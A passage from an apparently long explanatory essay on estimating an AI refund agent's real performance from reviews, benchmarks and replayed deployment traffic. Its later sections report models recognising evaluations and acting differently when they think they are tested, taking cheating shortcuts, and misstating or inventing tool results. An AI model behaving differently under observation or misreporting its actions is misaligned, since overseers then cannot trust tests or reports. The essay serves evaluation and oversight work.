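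The same rating can also mean different things in different settings. Among conversations the stand-in rated as satisfactory, the agent had failed in 24% of the retail ones and 62% of the airline ones. Airline tasks may be harder, but a buyer who used the retail figure to interpret airline ratings would greatly underestimate how many of the satisfactory conversations were failures.

Another language model judged the conversations. It could see the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was instructed to consider the refund or booking policy. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% were failures, compared with 40% of all conversations and 33% of those the stand-in rated favorably. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the improvement to access to evidence, but the two models also had different instructions, so some of it may come from better instructions.

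All these results come from annotators, simulated customers and invented tasks. A real customer has money at stake and can check a bank account a week later, but an annotator reading a transcript can't. Real reviews may therefore match the agent's actual success more closely than the annotators' ratings did, especially if customers write them after the refund is due. Bodhwani and colleagues haven't tested this on live customers. Later reviews also wouldn't reveal wrong approvals, because customers who receive undeserved refunds have no reason to complain.

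### Ratings from people using coding agents

The users in the OpenHands study had real work to finish. Chen and colleagues compared users' ratings with whether they kept the agent's work, as indicated by saving a version of the code or sending it to a shared repository. Satisfaction rose with both, but the correlations were only about 0.1. Users might rate an agent highly for a helpful explanation, or keep mediocre code because it was good enough, so neither ratings nor kept code fully reflects the quality of the agent's decisions.

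Chen and colleagues randomly assigned models to conversations, which makes their comparison more reliable than one based on ordinary reviews. Users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 8% higher than GPT-5. The researchers also sorted sessions into seven types of task and compared the ratings with seven benchmarks. GPT-5 scored higher on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of task. The two measures differed most on writing code from scratch, where GPT-5 was 19 points ahead on the benchmark but about 18% behind in users' ratings. For repairing automated build and test systems, GPT-5 led by more than 20% on both measures.

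Across the seven types of task, the gap in ratings between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 correlated at 0.66 with the gap in benchmark scores. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, Chen and colleagues report a weak negative correlation, given as −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the seven pairs of differences they print give about +0.3. With only seven points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, none of the three correlations for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 can be distinguished from zero.

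The disagreement over individual tasks doesn't show which measure is wrong. Most of the benchmarks test whether an agent can finish a well-specified task alone, while the users worked with it and changed their requests as they went. A company might reasonably give more weight to the benchmarks if it wants to hand over whole tasks, or to the ratings if its programmers will supervise every step. All three models are old by current standards, so the ranking is of little use to a buyer now.

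### Whether the reviewers' needs resemble the reader's

An agent's rating depends partly on who its customers are. Bodhwani and colleagues simulated customers with different personalities. The agents succeeded in 38% of conversations with anxious customers and 38% with sceptical hagglers, but the two groups' average satisfaction differed by 1.2 points out of 7. If the second deployment has more customers who are harder to please, the agent's rating will be lower there even if its decisions are just as good.

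A more serious problem arises when people need different things. Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment in *Beyond the Stars*. The 2,279 participants, all under 30 or over 50, chose among two paid quizzes about famous people and a safe task with a fixed payment. They earned more for each correct quiz answer, so the better quiz for each person was the one on which they would score higher.

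In some markets, one quiz was easier for everyone, while in others, one quiz suited younger people and the other suited older people. In each market with ratings, 30 participants entered one after another and saw each quiz's average rating and number of ratings. Bohren and colleagues compared the last 15 with participants who saw no ratings.

| Market | Ratings shown | Effect on average earnings |
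|---|---|---|
| Same quiz best for everyone | Average of all ratings | 14% higher than without ratings |
| Best quiz depends on age | Average of all ratings | No significant change |
| Best quiz depends on age | Separate averages for each age group | 13% higher than with a single average |

Self-selection can't explain the failure of the single average, because 97% of the people who took a quiz rated it. They had seen their scores and gave about half a star more for each extra pound they earned, so their ratings reflected their experience. But the average combined ratings from people for whom different quizzes were best.

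The single average did affect individuals' earnings. In an unplanned analysis, Bohren and colleagues found that younger participants earned £0.77 more for each star by which the ratings favoured the quiz that suited them. The same advantage lowered older participants' earnings by an estimated £0.19, which could be due to chance. Which quiz was rated higher depended partly on the tastes of those who happened to enter the market early. When a quiz's ratings were hidden until it had five, this dependence disappeared, but earnings didn't rise.

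Participants knew almost nothing about the quizzes except their ratings, so the gains are probably larger than they would be in a real market, where buyers have other information. The experiment's designers also knew that age was the feature that mattered, whereas B would have to work out which feature matters for refunds.

Approval may depend on the type of claim. Suppose 95% of A's reviewers with routine claims approve of the agent, but only 70% of those with disputed claims do. If 20% of A's claims are disputed, overall approval is 90%, which matches A's reviews. At B, where 60% of claims are disputed, the same rates would give 80%. B can make this correction only if A keeps the two groups' ratings separate.

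Separate ratings would still miss wrong approvals. Even if every wrongly refused customer complained, none of the 40 wrong approvals in A's audit would appear in the reviews. At the costs given earlier for B, those 40 would account for 60% of the losses from all 120 mistakes.

### What reviews are good for

Reviews come from real use, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. Chen and colleagues read 20 sessions with low ratings and found repeated failures behind the users' frustration, including missing software components and unresponsive servers. Users had often spent several messages trying to recover before they gave up.

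Using reviews to find a problem requires much weaker assumptions than using them to estimate how common it is. If one customer reports that the agent refunded someone else's order, and A's records confirm it, the agent can make that mistake, even if the reviewer isn't a typical customer. B can add such a case to its own tests. A lack of complaints is much weaker evidence that the agent avoids the mistake, because customers may not have noticed it or bothered to report it.

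Ratings are also the natural evidence for claims about customers' experience, such as whether they find the agent polite and easy to deal with, which B can't learn from a database check. Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of experience, and recommend measuring it alongside task success rather than substituting one for the other. B would still have to consider who wrote the reviews and how their expectations compare with those of its own customers.

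### What a review would need to record

A typical review might read "Refund approved in two minutes, five stars". B can't tell from this whether the claim was routine, whether the refund was correct or whether the agent decided it alone. The following details would make such reviews far more useful:

| What A would record | What B could do with it |
|---|---|
| How many customers had a claim decided, how many A asked for a review, and how many replied, by type of claim | Calculate how much the silent customers could change the result |
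| The type and value of the claim, and the evidence on file | Reweight the ratings to its own case mix |
| The decision, and whether an auditor found it correct | Check whether satisfaction follows decision quality for each type of claim |
| The dates of the decision, the payment and the review | Separate first impressions from reviews by customers who knew the outcome |
| The agent's version, its instructions and the refund policy in force | Leave out reviews of what is really a different agent |
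| Whether a member of staff stepped in | Avoid crediting the agent with someone else's correction |
| Whether the customer saw other reviews first | Allow for people adjusting their rating towards the average |

Karaman found that hotel guests who posted on a page showing earlier reviews moved their public ratings towards the displayed average more than guests who didn't see that average while posting.

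A can get most of this from its own records instead of asking customers. If it attaches the claim number to each review, it can look up the claim, the decision and the agent's version. Auditors would still have to judge whether each decision was correct, and they should include claims from customers who never left a review.

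## Benchmark scores

Benchmarks avoid two weaknesses of reviews. Every task counts towards the score, so nothing is missed the way it is when customers leave no review, and a program can check what the agent entered in the database. Suppose the vendor of the refund agent tells B that the agent scores 80% on a public retail benchmark. That score estimates how often the agent succeeds on the kinds of task the benchmark's designers chose, with their tools, their limits on time and steps, and their definition of success.

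The choice of tasks alone can make a score misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline tasks, presumably because refusing was the right response to many of the requests. If 90% of B's refund claims are valid, an agent that never pays anyone would be right about only 10% of them.

Even when the score doesn't carry over to B, the ranking of agents might, and so might the pattern of success across types of task. If the pattern holds, B could audit a small sample of routine claims and use the result to estimate the agent's success on the other types of task. B should consider the score, the ranking and the pattern separately, because the evidence for each is different.

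### Rankings on new tasks

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.85 from Bandel and colleagues, who compared agents on six benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If scores follow a bell curve, the agent that scores higher on one benchmark in a randomly chosen pair also scores higher on the second about 61% of the time at a correlation of 0.32 and about 83% of the time at 0.85, compared with 50% at a correlation of 0.

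A ranking can also change within a single benchmark. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 149 registered teams, whose agents diagnosed faults and planned maintenance for industrial equipment such as chillers. All the agents used the same language model. In one track, teams could change only how the agent planned its work, and in the other only how it carried out the plan. Teams saw their scores on 11 public scenarios. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about other kinds of equipment. Most teams dropped out, which left 20 entries in the planning track and 13 in the execution track.

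| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Average public score | 54.0% | 54.6% |
| Average hidden score | 42.7% | 53.2% |
| Correlation between public and hidden rankings | 0.69 | −0.13 |
| Largest change in an entry's rank | 8 places | 9 places |

In planning, the ranking partly carried over, although the average score fell by 11 points. In execution, the ranking changed even though the average hardly did. The public leader fell from 73% to 45%, while two other entries rose from 45% to 64%.

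Thirteen entries are too few to support Patel and colleagues' conclusion that public execution scores carry no information about hidden performance. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95% range of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution correlation and treats the result as only suggestive. Scores from 11 scenarios are also very rough. An agent that solves half of such scenarios in the long run would score between 36% and 64% only about three times in four. The order would therefore have changed a good deal even if the hidden scenarios had been about the same equipment. Some of the drop in planning scores may also be due to chance, because the organisers picked each team's best public result, and the best of several results is often a lucky one.

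The pattern across task types was more consistent. In both phases, the three hardest scenarios were about work orders, which require long reasoning over maintenance records. But other evidence suggests that the pattern depends on the scaffold, the software around the model. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves without making it better or worse overall. If B plans to run the agent in its own software, it can't assume that the vendor's list of strong and weak areas will still apply.

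An agent's benchmark score can depend on details that a label such as "work order" leaves out. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* describes a study in which an agent passed 84.1% of scenarios about bearings but 42.7% of scenarios about motors, although both sets had the same format. When the requests were as vague as those of real operators, the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%.

### What a correlation tells a buyer about one agent

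*Beyond Static Leaderboards* proposes judging benchmarks by their predictive validity, which it defines as the correlation between agents' ranks on the benchmark and their ranks on tasks outside it. It suggests three increasingly hard tests: holding back a random part of the tasks, holding back a whole category, and rewording the tasks without changing what they require. The paper says its concern about rankings would be unfounded if the correlations reached 0.85.

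Caban uses the term more strictly, to mean that a score predicts performance in real deployment. The three tests don't measure that, because the outside tasks still come from a benchmark. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that it has no data connecting its rankings with outcomes such as how often human operators override an agent.

Even when benchmark scores correlate very highly with performance in deployment, B can't be sure how well a particular agent will perform at B. Suppose three agents score 90%, 80% and 70% on a benchmark, and 60%, 50% and 40% at B. The correlation is 1, but if B buys the best agent expecting 90%, it will get 60%.

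A more typical correlation of 0.69 leaves considerable uncertainty about each agent. If agents' success rates at B follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, knowing an agent's benchmark score reduces that standard deviation only to about 7 points. This calculation also requires having tried enough agents at B to know how benchmark scores relate to success there.

The correlation also depends on which agents the comparison includes. Including very weak agents raises it because they come last everywhere, but B is probably choosing among a few strong ones. The order of strong agents is harder to predict and can reverse with a change in case mix alone, as in the earlier example of A's agent and its challenger.

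### When people are part of the system

In most benchmarks, the agent receives a complete description of the problem, and its answer is final. Real users decide what to tell the agent and what to do with its answer. A randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), measured how much difference this makes.

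Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the best action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups each consulted a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

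| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the best course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the best course of action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

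The control group, which had no model, chose the best course of action about as often as the people with access to one. It was better than they were at naming a relevant condition, even though their model was right more than 90% of the time. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate somewhat below half.

Two problems kept participants from reaching correct answers. First, participants left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description, and participants mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those. Second, participants couldn't tell which suggestions were right. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants' final lists were only slightly more accurate. The models also gave inconsistent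 advice. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Scores on an exam benchmark didn't predict these failures. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it answered that scenario correctly. Across scenarios, exam scores and participants' results were largely unrelated. Command R+ was the weakest model alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, though that lead could be due to chance.

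The participants acted out written scenarios. People with real symptoms might describe them more fully, or might be too worried to do so. The experiment also ran from August to October 2024, with models much less capable than today's. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but considered it unclear whether people using them would do better.

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and real users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The study tested the models alone, so it doesn't show how they perform with real users.

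*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) comes closer to testing conversation. In July 2026, it tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on scripted messages from patients. A script supplies the decisive facts on schedule whether or not the model asks for them, so for two of the cases the paper added a simulated patient who answered only the questions the model asked.

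Refund agents are exposed mainly to the first kind of loss, in which the user leaves out relevant facts. A customer may not think to mention that the parcel arrived open, and a benchmark that includes this fact in the file doesn't test whether the agent would ask. The second kind, in which the user fails to pick out the right suggestion, doesn't arise when the agent pays the refund itself, but it also matters if B's staff will make the final decision on the agent's advice.

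### Simulated users

Bean and colleagues also ran their experiment with language models playing the participants, as models play the customer in many customer-service benchmarks. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, naming a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and choosing the best course of action in 57.3%. They also varied less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated participants chose the best course of action or none did. Their performance on a scenario only weakly predicted real participants' choices of action, and did not predict whether real participants named a relevant condition.

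Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, made a similar comparison with retail tasks from the benchmark τ-bench, such as returning or changing an order. The agent was always GPT-4o, but its success rate on 115 tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models simulated the customer.

For the comparison with people, the researchers ran every task five times with a simulated customer and sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded. They chose three tasks at each of the six possible levels, from zero successes to five, so the agent's average success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% in simulation. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted four tasks each.

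The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with the American participants. This is close to 50% only because larger errors partly cancelled out. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on the tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation.

Part of the first gap may come from how the tasks were selected. An agent that succeeds on a task 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing it five times in a row, so the agent probably failed some of the "impossible" tasks by chance. Selection doesn't explain the drop from 60% to 39%, because GPT-4o averaged about 68% across all the retail tasks, and a rerun would more likely have raised the scores on those tasks than lowered them. With only three tasks per level, though, one unusual task could account for much of the difference.

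Seshadri and colleagues summarise the mismatch as the average gap, across the six levels, between success with people and success in simulation. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Average gap from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| US, White speakers of Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 points |
| US, Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 points |
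| India | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

Each group had about 40 people, so chance would produce an average gap of roughly 5 points even if the simulator were perfect. Differences in success between countries weren't statistically significant, but the difference between the two American dialects was, and it grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded with 52.1% of speakers of one dialect and 33.4% of speakers of the other, although the latter group had only 22 people.

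Real and simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of those with people, where the customer had usually misunderstood or left out part of the task. A vendor that improves its agent by studying simulated failures may therefore work on the wrong problem.

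These results cover only one old agent, and the participants were following instructions rather than returning their own goods. B can test its own candidates with the design used in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which replaces τ-bench's simulated users with people and keeps the agent and scoring the same. Any difference in success beyond chance must then come from the users.

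### Errors in scoring

Even a benchmark with suitable tasks and realistic customers can produce a wrong score. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* reports an audit of τ-bench's scoring program. The program judges whether an agent has succeeded by comparing the database after the conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced. It creates the second version by resetting the database and carrying out those actions, and it never restores the agent's version.

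This does no harm when the benchmark's own software runs the test, because it records the agent's result before the reset. But if an outside harness scores the conversation again afterwards, it reads a database that already contains the right answer, so an agent can pass the database check whatever it did. In the 4,320 conversations that the audit corrected, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent's score fell by 24 to 34 points, and a different agent ranked first.

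The contest for industrial agents had a simpler error. The organisers meant one component to count for 10% of the score, but they recorded it on a scale from 0 to 1 and the others on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had almost no effect on the total. Patel and colleagues calculate that correcting the scale would have swapped first and second place.

B's own measure of success may also differ from the benchmark's. Live services usually lack the answer key that a benchmark has, so many companies have a language model judge the conversations instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* compares the two methods on 2,160 airline and retail conversations. When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the answer key only 56.2% of the time.

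The most worrying disagreements were about actions that the company's policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking that wasn't eligible. Human annotators confirmed 11 of these, and the judge passed at least 10. A stronger judge passed 6. When the stronger judge also had the policy document, it caught all 11 but rejected most of the conversations in which the agent had acted correctly. So an 80% score on the vendor's benchmark and an 80% score from B's own judge may reflect quite different levels of quality.

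Like the 88% at A, a benchmark's pass rate leaves out how serious the failures are. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* mentions agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

### Scores that are too low

Benchmarks can also understate how well an agent would do in deployment. Many stop an agent after a fixed time or number of tokens and count the unfinished task as a failure. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes cases in which slightly more efficient agents scored much higher only because they finished in time. It also cites evidence that agents on cybersecurity tasks keep improving as their token budget grows by several orders of magnitude.

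Benchmark records that show which tasks ran out of time can be used to calculate how much the time limit might matter. Suppose the refund agent scores 80% and the limit cut off another 12% of tasks. With unlimited time, its success rate would be between 80% and 92%. A rival that scores 84% and ran out of time on 1% of tasks would get between 84% and 85%. The rival ranks higher on the benchmark, but either agent could be better at B if customers are willing to wait a few more minutes. If B's limits are tighter than the benchmark's, the benchmark scores will be too high for B.

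Other faults can also make agents' scores too low. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that a scoring bug lowered one model's result by 16% and that overly strict grading lowered another's by 17%. Supplying a missing tool has often raised performance by more than 10%. Errors and ambiguities in τ-bench's airline tasks made leading agents look less dependable than they were, understating how often they succeeded in all five of five attempts by nearly 50%.

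Whether a limit counts as a fault depends on what someone uses the score to judge. If B will run the agent with the benchmark's 20-step limit, the failures at step 20 belong in the estimate. They are misleading only when the vendor or B uses the score to judge what the agent could do without that limit.

### Benchmarks as a screening tool

Defenders of benchmarks can accept most of this and still argue that B should start with one. Running an agent on a fixed list of tasks is cheap compared with a trial and puts no customers at risk. B can also repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, and a sudden drop in the score is a useful warning even if the score never matched B's claims.

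There is good evidence that benchmarks can compare agents cheaply. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) tested six ways of choosing a smaller set of tasks from eight benchmarks, and found that the smaller sets preserved rankings better than scores. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks, instead of using one, raises the reliability of a ranking of models from about 0.44 to 0.75. Reliability is the share of the variation between models' results that reflects lasting differences between them. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000, but about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of roughly 0.71 for $8,144.

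Hardy and colleagues also checked their pooled ranking against four benchmarks they hadn't used. The ranking put about 89% of pairs of models in the same order as those benchmarks did, compared with 73% for a simple average of scores. Each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and the outside evidence again came from benchmarks rather than deployments.

These figures are for models. Complete systems had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99 within each benchmark, whereas models judged apart from their scaffolds had between 0.15 and 0.84. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the lower figures by at most 0.10, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of scaffolds tested. B should therefore look for the score of the exact product it would install, and give less weight to the score of the model inside it.

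*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* argues that a benchmark can rank agents without reliably measuring the underlying ability. That is true only if the benchmark's flaws affect all agents about equally. The flaws found in the τ-bench audit affected agents unequally, and correcting the scores changed which agent came first. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also report in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Some may change their behaviour more than others when they do.

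A large benchmark lead is much safer to act on than a small one. Suppose the correlation between the benchmark and B is 0.69, as in the contest's planning track, and agents' benchmark scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. An agent that leads another by 5 points on the benchmark would be better at B about 64% of the time, and one that leads by 20 points would be better about 92% of the time.

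B can therefore use a benchmark to drop agents that are far behind, after checking that they didn't just run out of time, and then test the rest on its own claims. Dropping the best agent because it scored 5 points lower could be much worse for B than spending a few more days testing a weak one, and B would probably never discover the mistake.

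## Tests replayed from real deployment traffic

Even a benchmark with B's mix of claims can give a wrong figure if the agent decides differently when it recognises a test. Suppose an agent approves 5% of false claims when it thinks a conversation is a test and 20% when it thinks the conversation is real. It recognises 90% of the benchmark's conversations as tests and mistakes 5% of B's live conversations for tests. It will then approve 6.5% of false claims on the benchmark and about 19% at B.

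A selection diagram shows this possibility as an S node pointing at the decision. In a drug trial, that node does no harm because the experimenters choose the treatment. In a test of an agent, the agent makes the decision, so the results show only how it treats each kind of claim when tested. Reweighting the results changes how much each kind of claim counts, but not how the agent treats it. B could avoid the problem by counting only the test conversations that the agent believed were real, if B knew which ones those were.

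### How well models recognise tests

Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

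A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested, and a model that does consider it may not say so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Anyone counting only the unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model noticed fewer tests.

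Examining a model's internal states doesn't yet solve this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found internal signals that partly separated tests from real use in six models, but these signals barely predicted which answers would mention a test. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. None of the tools they tried for reading internal states reliably predicted when the symbol would appear.

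### Whether recognition changes decisions

In some experiments, telling a model that it is being tested changes its behaviour substantially. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick, tentative test using a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding one line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced how often Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. *WARP*, a study of agents that use web browsers, found that announcing a test cut the success of attacks on one benchmark by 10.9 points, while an unrelated line of the same length did not. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a similar announcement greatly reduced a bias in almost all the models that received it.

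Knecht and colleagues, cited by Donnelly and colleagues, added or removed remarks about being tested in the reasoning of several open-weight models and saw at most small effects on the answers. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an earlier experiment in which removing such remarks did increase covert behaviour.

The model's beliefs about the test's purpose may explain part of the disagreement. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied agents that met a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the test's real objective shifted their success rate substantially, and giving them a false objective shifted it in the opposite direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in one model,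 which complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it reasoned that the user was testing its abilities than when it reasoned that the user was testing its limits.

Tests can therefore make an agent look worse as well as better. All six models in Hsu and Arnesen's study did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. A refund agent that thinks it is being tested on customer service might approve more doubtful claims than it would at work, and one that suspects a fraud test might approve fewer. B can't correct for this by subtracting a few points from every score.

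Reports often omit how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic judged this awareness to have shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little indication of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

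### How deployment simulation works

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists several remedies, including suppressing a model's awareness that it is being tested and making tests more like deployment. Suppressing awareness isn't enough. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* notes that a model may mistake a test for deployment and still act differently in deployment, because the test leaves out something about the deployment. Replaying real conversations largely addresses both the awareness and the omissions.

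Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this before it releases a model:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the model now in use, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
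4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehaviour, and use its rate among the replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to live conversations and compare the two rates.

B could do the same with its own customers' conversations and a candidate agent. It would get the case mix from the conversations and the choices from the agent, which are two of the three factors in the transport formula. B would need another source for the third factor, the consequences.

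Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, inventing tool results, and asking for needless confirmation. Another model graded the last reply in each conversation. The sample left out business accounts, companies that reach the model through their own software, and conversations with attached files, so it would not cover a retailer whose agent examines photographs of damaged goods.

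### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. In 13 cases, the live rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, made of conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, was correct in 7 (54%). Three of its six failures concerned extremist content, which no model produced in that test, so it predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was correct in 9 of 10 and the existing test in 7.

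OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour across 60 forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the live rates, while reusing the live rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, as the forecast gives about 0.87.

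Williams and colleagues had registered a prediction that the simulation would beat this simple method, but the results didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better on 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the other 9. A company deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

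They also revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before looking at the live results. They later found that a copying error had made the previous rate for one misbehaviour look much too low. Correcting it weakened the case for the simulation, and they reported the corrected result.

Five of the 20 forecasts show how mixed the results were. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
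|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in invented tool results almost exactly, while a forecast based on the old rate would have missed it. Its worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. In calculator hacking, the model uses a web browser to do sums while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation was better at discovering this behaviour than at predicting how common it would be. In a retrospective test, the automated search would have found it in GPT-5.1, where it first appeared, before that model's release.

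B should replay its current agent as well as the candidate and compare the two replays, which cancels any error that affects both equally. In the harassment row, comparing the forecast of 36.5 with GPT-5.2's live rate of 56.0 suggests a fall of a third, but the live rate rose. GPT-5.2's simulated rate was only 37.6, so the simulation understated harassment for both models. Across the 20 misbehaviours, eight forecasts differed from GPT-5.2's live rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and only five of those were right about the direction of change.

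### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation than it does live. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release.

| Comparison | What differs | Factor of the transport formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations and on its own | The conversations | Case mix |
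| GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations and GPT-5.4 live | The tools and the software that runs the model | The agent's choices |
| None | | The consequences of those choices |

The two errors multiply. Suppose B replays a candidate on last month's claims and predicts 10 wrong approvals per 1,000. After the launch, a replay on the new claims gives 12, but the live agent makes 30. The change in claims accounts for a factor of 1.2 and the unfaithful simulation for a factor of 2.5, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 3. The errors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that both errors were small.

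For GPT-5.4, the largest forecast errors came mainly from the simulation. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so the simulation must have contributed a factor of at least 8 to the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect the simulation was unfaithful mainly because they ran the models through different software from the live service. They have since corrected the mismatch.

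This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what customers will ask. B can measure part of the problem before launch by replaying its current agent on that agent's own conversations and comparing the results with its live record. But the candidate may use the tools differently, so its error may differ.

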